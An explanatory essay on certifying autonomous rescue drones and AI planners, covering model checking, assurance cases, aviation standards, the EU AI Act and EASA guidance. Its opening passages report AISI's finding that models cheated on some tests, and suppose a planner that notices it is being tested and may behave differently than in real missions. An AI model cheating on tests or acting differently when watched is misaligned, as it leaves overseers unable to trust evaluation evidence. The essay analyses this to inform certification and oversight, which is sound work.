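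Suppose the emergency service runs its language-model planner through 1,000 simulated missions, and the planner never sends a drone into a no-fly zone. If the missions are independent and resemble real ones, the service can be 95 per cent confident that the true violation rate is below 0.3 per cent. Flights into a no-fly zone are easy to check against a map, but other misbehaviour is harder to detect. AISI treats the rates of cheating it found in some of its tests as lower bounds, because its cheating detector may have missed some cases.

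The tests are weaker evidence if the model can distinguish them from real missions, since it may behave differently in each. AISI's report on oversight also examines how well today's methods would continue to work as models become more capable.

If the planner's written reasoning mentions a possible test in 960 of the 1,000 missions, a cautious certifier might count only the other 40. With no failures in 40 missions, the service can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below 7.2 per cent, which is 24 times the bound from all 1,000. The new bound may be too high, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it always does. It may also be too low, because a model might suspect a test without saying so, and the 40 missions may differ from real ones in other ways.

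Bad test results are less affected by whether the planner suspected it was being tested. If the planner sends a drone into a no-fly zone during a test, the certifier knows that this can happen. The proof for the 500-foot shield doesn't depend on the pilot's suspicions either, because it covers every action the pilot could propose.

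## What a certifier needs besides a proof

A shield can keep a drone at or below 500 feet whatever its pilot proposes, but someone has to choose that limit, find out how strong the gusts get, and answer for the harm if either judgement is wrong. The certification framework by Fisher and colleagues helps separate these tasks by dividing an autonomous system's decisions into three layers, which get their requirements from different sources and suit different methods of checking.

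| Layer | What it does in a rescue drone | Where its requirements come from | Main ways to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Keeps the drone level and on course | Physics and the limits of the aircraft | Control theory, simulation and flight tests |
| Rules | Avoids other aircraft, stays out of no-fly zones, hands over control | Regulations and the emergency service's procedures | Model checking, testing and runtime monitoring |
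| Principles | Chooses what to do when no rule fits, or when following the rules would do harm | Priorities that the public and its regulators can accept | Model checking of explicit reasons |

Suppose a drone is flying to a collapsed school when a gust hits it. The reactions layer changes the motor speeds many times a second to keep it level, and the rules of the air don't cover motor speeds. Then a helicopter crosses its path, and the rules layer turns the drone away. Finally, its battery starts to fail. The drone can now reach only a closed road and a hospital's helicopter pad, and the rules forbid landing on either, so the principles layer has to choose which rule to break.

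The switch from rules to principles needs a requirement of its own, or the drone could treat any inconvenient rule as optional. An engineer might try

AG (drone breaks a rule → no available action obeys every rule)

This works for the failing battery but not for the drone that must either cross a geofence or crash among houses. If no written rule forbids crashing among houses, the formula requires the drone to crash there. The engineer could instead allow a breach whenever every lawful action would do more harm, but someone would then have to define "more harm".

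Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing the principles layer, although testing is routine for the other two layers. They developed the framework mainly for single machines and argue that it extends to groups. But in a mixed team of people and machines, a commander who takes manual control replaces the top two layers, while the autopilot usually still holds the drone level. The certifier then needs two sets of requirements for those top layers, one for the software and one for the person.

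### Requirements from a pilot's licence

When Fisher and colleagues derive requirements from a pilot's licence, they also ask which laws apply, when breaking them is justified, and what assumptions about the user are built into the aircraft's controls.

Replacing a pilot with software can remove requirements as well as add them. An autopilot that flies only at cruising altitude needs no requirement about landing, though every pilot must learn to land. Software also does not need to be tested for human traits such as a big ego. Requirements that arise from the controls are easier to overlook. In one accident, an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely. The alerts were designed for a user who could do that, so software in the pilot's place would need either the same ability or different alerts.

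In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, Costello and Xu carried out much of this process for one task, landing a large naval helicopter at an unprepared site. US Navy pilots use a checklist called SWEEP (size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power). They practise it in 17 training events totalling 36 flight hours and qualify only when their commanding officer trusts their judgement. Costello and Xu interviewed senior officers, followed junior pilots through the process and reduced the task to ten conditions, such as "the site is clear of obstructions" and "the wind is within limits".

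Their program chooses a site, checks the conditions, plans a route and keeps checking until touchdown. If a condition fails on the way down, it takes the escape route and starts again. The program can pick any site within these limits. They entered the conditions into PVS, a theorem prover (a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof). They also tried 11 imaginary sites. One met all ten conditions, and each of the others failed a different one. The model accepted only the site that met all ten.

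That test was not very demanding, because ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 possible patterns and a rule that requires all ten accepts exactly one of them. It is harder to judge whether each condition holds. For example, a pilot has to tell from about 200 feet up whether an obstruction is a tumbleweed, which rotor wash can blow out of the way, or a tall bush, which can tip the aircraft over. In the model, the program is assumed to classify obstructions correctly. Costello and Xu state that they have not verified the software and that each assumption becomes a requirement at a lower level.

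The published design may also have a gap. The program checks whether the helicopter has enough fuel to get home only at the start of each landing attempt. Unless the required amount includes an allowance for a failed approach, a helicopter that starts with just over that amount could abandon the landing and then have too little fuel to return. A lower-level requirement might cover this case, and a certifier should ask whether one does.

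Four senior officers agreed that the program's procedure adequately modelled a fully qualified pilot on this mission, provided the assumptions were valid. They decide which pilots qualify, so they were the right people to ask. But they had helped write the requirements, so the certifier would still want a review by someone who had not helped write them.

Fisher and colleagues want regulators to state which rules a system must obey, what those rules should achieve together, how much work the system must handle and what it must never do. Prohibitions are easy to leave out when they seem obvious. One example they give is that a radiation therapy machine must never fire unless hospital staff have activated it. The equivalent for the drone team might be that a drone must never release a box above a person.

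### Where a formal proof already counts

Aviation regulators already accept proofs for some purposes. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. At the higher levels, developers have to meet more objectives, such as tracing every requirement to the code that implements it. DO-333, a 2011 supplement, lets them meet some of these objectives with formal methods, including model checking and theorem proving, instead of certain reviews and tests. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests with proofs on the A380.

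Under the supplement, developers must write the requirements in a notation with an exact meaning, show that the method never reports a false property as true, and justify every assumption. They must still run tests on the computer that will be used in flight.

Tool qualification deals with mistakes in the model checker. If developers skip some work because of a tool's output and don't check that output in another way, they have to show that the tool is dependable enough for the purpose. The amount of evidence required depends on the damage a mistake could do. A model checker requires less evidence than a program that generates flight code, because it can only miss an error, while the code generator can put one into the aircraft.

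EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposes the same principle for tools that use AI. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This reasoning could also apply to model checkers that produce certificates a simpler program can check. Engineers would then need to qualify only the simpler program.

This route has limited use for Abeywickrama and Ramchurn's drone study. A check of the drone's rules could help show that a design meets its requirements, but it would not count toward certifying the flight code until someone connected the hand-written model to that code. A check of the commanders' part of the model would not count at all, because DO-178C applies to software.

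According to Fisher and colleagues, existing aviation standards contain relatively little about autonomous operation. DO-178C also starts from the requirements given to the software team. If the aircraft's designers forget to require that a drone ask before crashing into a hangar, the programmers can deliver a drone that doesn't ask and still meet every objective in the standard.

### Ten things to add to the file

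| What the certifier needs | Why the drone team's proof is not enough |
|---|---|
| Requirements from a recognised authority | Proving that the drone refuses a commander doesn't give its engineers the right to decide when it may |
| Hazard analysis | The checker finds only dangers that somebody has put in the model |
| Tests and field data | Only measurements can show how often reports arrive late or sensors miss an aircraft |
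| Operator training | The formulae assume that commanders respond correctly, and people have to learn how |
| Independent assessment | Engineers who misread a rule can make the same mistake in the program and the formula |
| Records for investigators | A model contains flights that could happen, and an investigator needs the one that did |
| Change control | The proof covers one version of the design |
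| Monitoring after approval | Sensors wear out, and new kinds of air traffic appear |
| Liability | An injured person needs to know who must pay |
| A legitimate decision on acceptable risk | A probability of injury doesn't settle whether people should have to accept it |

Hazard analysis is harder for autonomous systems than for older machines. Fisher and colleagues point out that certifiers often assume that the dangers are finite, that engineers can identify them in advance, and that they stay the same for the system's lifetime. None of these assumptions holds in a disaster area, where someone may put up a crane overnight or a local resident may launch an unregistered drone.

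Tests have a different weakness because rare failures take too long to observe. Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, put the usual limit for catastrophic failures in aviation at less than one in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 34 years for a fleet of 10,000 drones flying day and night. A regulator might accept one failure in 100,000 hours for a small drone, but even that would take 300,000 hours to show. A proof can cover rare combinations of events that no test programme would reach, and the test hours can then be used to check the proof's assumptions.

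Liability also depends on who operates the drone and where. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so an injured person may be able to claim against the company that wrote it. A proof might help that company's defence, but it wouldn't decide how a court divides the blame between the company and an emergency service that put a tired commander on duty.

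### An assurance case for manual control

An assurance case puts all this material together. Fisher and colleagues describe it as a structured argument that a system is good enough for a particular job, judged on a stated concern such as safety. It divides an overall claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

The drone study has a rule that a commander can fly a drone by hand unless the drone is avoiding something or low on battery. The overall claim might be that handing over control of this drone, running this software version, is acceptably safe on daytime searches by trained commanders. These conditions limit the claim, so it would not cover a night flight.

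| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| These are the right grounds for refusal | Hazard analysis, and approval by the emergency service and the regulator |
| The design follows the rule | Model checking, with a check that requests and emergencies both occur |
| The flight software follows the design | Tracing from the design to the code, and tests on the drone's own computer |
| The drone recognises emergencies | Sensor trials in rain, dust and poor light |
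| Commanders notice when they lose control | Trials with tired commanders, and training records |
| All of this stays true | Flight records, monitoring and a fresh review after each change |

Model checking supports only the claim about the design. The results on unmanned aircraft by Webster and colleagues would support the same kind of claim in a case for their aircraft. The other claims mostly cover the premises that a proof about a model does not establish.

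The case is most useful when some of the evidence turns out badly. Suppose radio tests show that reports from the drone can arrive two steps late. The proof assumed no delay, so the claim about the design no longer has support. The engineers could respond by giving the drone the final say, so that it ignores manual commands from the moment it starts avoiding something. The new formula is

AG not (drone avoiding and drone obeying manual commands)

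Both parts now concern only the drone, so late reports can't make the formula false. But a commander whose screen is two steps behind may still believe the commands are working. The repair makes the claim about the design easier to prove, but the claim about the commanders now needs more evidence. The model checker's results alone would show an improvement and not the new burden on the commanders.

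The case also leads to a number that someone has to accept or reject. Suppose the service makes 10,000 handovers a year, the drone takes control back in 2 per cent of them, the commander fails to notice in 5 per cent of those, and one in 50 of these mistakes injures somebody. These illustrative figures give

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.2 injuries a year

or one every five years. The service might find this acceptable if the drones locate dozens of casualties sooner. The people at risk may not be the people who benefit, however, and they had no part in writing the formulae. A body that answers to both groups should make the decision.

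Aviation regulators have begun to consider how to count such benefits. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of EASA's latest guidance, a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance lowered by one level. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic kinds of failure.

### The law and the standards in late 2026

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for dispatching emergency services, so the drone team's planning agent could qualify. For dispatch systems, however, the provider carries out the assessment itself. This is not certification by the definition that Fisher and colleagues use, because no independent body determines whether the system complies. The Act may not even cover the planning agent, because the Act's definition of AI excludes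 programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, which are also the easiest programs to model-check.

Article 14 of the Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. Model checking could help with the override, for example by proving that a commander has a strategy for rejecting any plan, but it can't show that commanders won't just approve every plan. The Act also requires tests against measures set in advance, so a proof could support the technical documentation but not replace the tests.

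None of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists individually, which include emergency dispatch, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review. When the amendment was published, the European Commission still had to issue guidelines on risk management and quality management, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

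For aircraft, Article 108 of the Act instead changes EU aviation law so that the Act's requirements apply through aviation rules, which EASA is now drafting. EASA published a first proposal, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in November 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had still not responded to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

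The drone team spans two levels of EASA's scale of autonomy. At Level 1, AI assists people. At Level 2, it takes automatic decisions or actions under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. A drone that answers to a commander is at Level 2, but when it loses its radio link and has to choose a crash site, it is at Level 3. The November proposal covers only systems that assist people or cooperate with them, so it would not cover the choice of crash site, which is the decision that most needs a rule.

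In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a concept paper that covers Level 3 and symbolic AI. Symbolic AI reasons from explicit knowledge and is the closest match to the agents in most model-checking research. But the paper is guidance for consultation, and comments closed only in August. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* summarises the paper's aim as bounded and managed uncertainty, on the grounds that nobody can exhaustively verify a system that learns or reasons. That claim is too pessimistic for a small set of explicit rules, which a model checker can cover completely, but reasonable for a large language model.

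A public rescue service may be outside EASA's rules, because EU aviation law mostly exempts search and rescue flights by public authorities, although a country can choose to apply the law to them. For exempt flights, the national authority would have to decide what evidence it wants. Neither it nor EASA normally certifies a whole team of drones, planners and commanders.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority applies its existing rules to AI, including systems with increasing autonomy, and judges such systems by outcomes. In its February 2024 guidance, assurance means setting explicit targets for how safe, secure and robust a system must be, and having ways to show that it always meets them. Model checking can support a claim about what a system always does, but the applicant still has to persuade the regulator that the model is adequate.

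Two voluntary standards deal more directly with autonomy. BS 8611, which the British Standards Institution revised in 2023, is a guide to the ethical design of robots that helps designers identify possible ethical harms and reduce the risk. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Summarising a Framework for the Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that they knew of no other standard that covered truly autonomous systems. The second standard, IEEE 7001, was a draft when Fisher and colleagues first described it, and the engineering association IEEE has since finished it. It sets testable levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators.

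| Law or standard | Status in December 2026 | What a model-checking result could do |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | In use | Replace some reviews and tests of airborne software |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties begin in December 2027 and August 2028 | Support the documentation, alongside tests |
| EASA's rules on AI | Proposed | Not settled |
| UK aviation guidance | In use alongside existing rules | Support a claim about safety if the regulator finds it convincing |
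| IEEE 7001 | Published, voluntary | Help to show that explanations are accurate |
| BS 8611 | Published, voluntary | Test a safeguard after people have identified the harm |

Only DO-333 sets out how developers can use model checking to meet a certification objective, and it was written for software that implements requirements other people have chosen.

### Approving once or approving in stages

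A traditional approval applies to a fixed design, so its supporters can point out that everyone knows what the regulator examined and who is responsible for later changes. Regulators can also respond to problems found after approval. Aviation authorities, for example, order repairs and withdraw approvals when new dangers appear.

Supporters of dynamic certification reply that this comes too late for systems that learn or work in unpredictable places. They want regulators to be involved from the design stage and to approve particular uses in particular settings, extending or withdrawing approval as evidence arrives. Medicines go through a similar process, with small trials before wider use and monitoring afterwards.

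The regulator might first allow the drone team to make handovers only over an empty training ground. After 300 handovers without a failure, it could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent fail there. But that figure doesn't carry over to a town, where buildings block the radio and more aircraft pass overhead, so the count has to start again. The proof still applies in the town if its assumptions hold there. The regulator could use a list of those assumptions to decide which measurements to repeat each time it extends the permission.

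Each extension of a staged approval exposes new people to a system the regulator is still learning about, and residents of a disaster area can't give consent the way volunteers in a drug trial can. An emergency service that has bought the drones and trained its staff will also press for the next extension. Staged approval seems better than a single decision for a team whose work changes this much, but only if the regulator has the money and independence to refuse an extension.

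*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* proposes that the system do part of the monitoring itself. The system checks whether it is still within the limits under which a regulator certified it, and acts if it is about to leave them. Despite the name, it doesn't issue or renew its own certificate. Its checks require a safety model, drawn from the assurance case, which contains the limits and assumptions, and a self model, which describes how each part of the system should behave.

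Suppose the self model includes a sensor that should send 20 updates a second. If the rate drops to ten, the system can conclude that the sensor is faulty, tell the operator and rely on other sensors. A sensor that sends wrong readings at the right rate is harder to detect. For the drone team, the proof about manual control could supply one limit. If the engineers proved the rule for reports at most one step late, the drone could measure the delay and refuse new handovers whenever it exceeded one step.

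This would help by having the drone check an assumption of the proof in flight, but it works only for assumptions the drone can measure. A drone can time a message, but it can't easily detect that a commander has stopped paying attention, and it can't detect a hazard that nobody included in the safety model. A computer fault could also disable both the check and the function it protects. EASA's concept paper includes a partial solution, in which an independent system takes over monitoring from a human. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* calls this delegated oversight. The certifier would then have to assess that system too.

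### Approvals so far

Railways provide the best precedent for approving software based on proofs. Line 14 of the Paris metro has run without drivers since it opened in 1998, and its builders used machine-checked proofs to develop the safety-critical software. Fisher and colleagues report that rail authorities require known best practice for such software, including formal methods. Because of the cost, companies verify only the most critical functions this way, mainly signalling and braking. The software for those functions follows fixed rules on a protected track and doesn't have to weigh one harm against another.

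There seems to be no public example of a regulator approving an autonomous aircraft, or a mixed team, because someone had verified how it makes decisions. A military authority might have done so without publishing it. But in 2020, Costello and Xu wrote that the US Navy had no approved process for certifying aircraft that respond to situations nobody had programmed them for. In Europe, the rules that might create such a process for civil aircraft are still proposals.

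The Navy had already cleared the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, by not having it make that kind of decision. An operator on the ground is responsible for its safety. If the radio link fails, the helicopter lands at a point the operator chose before take-off, without checking whether the site is clear.
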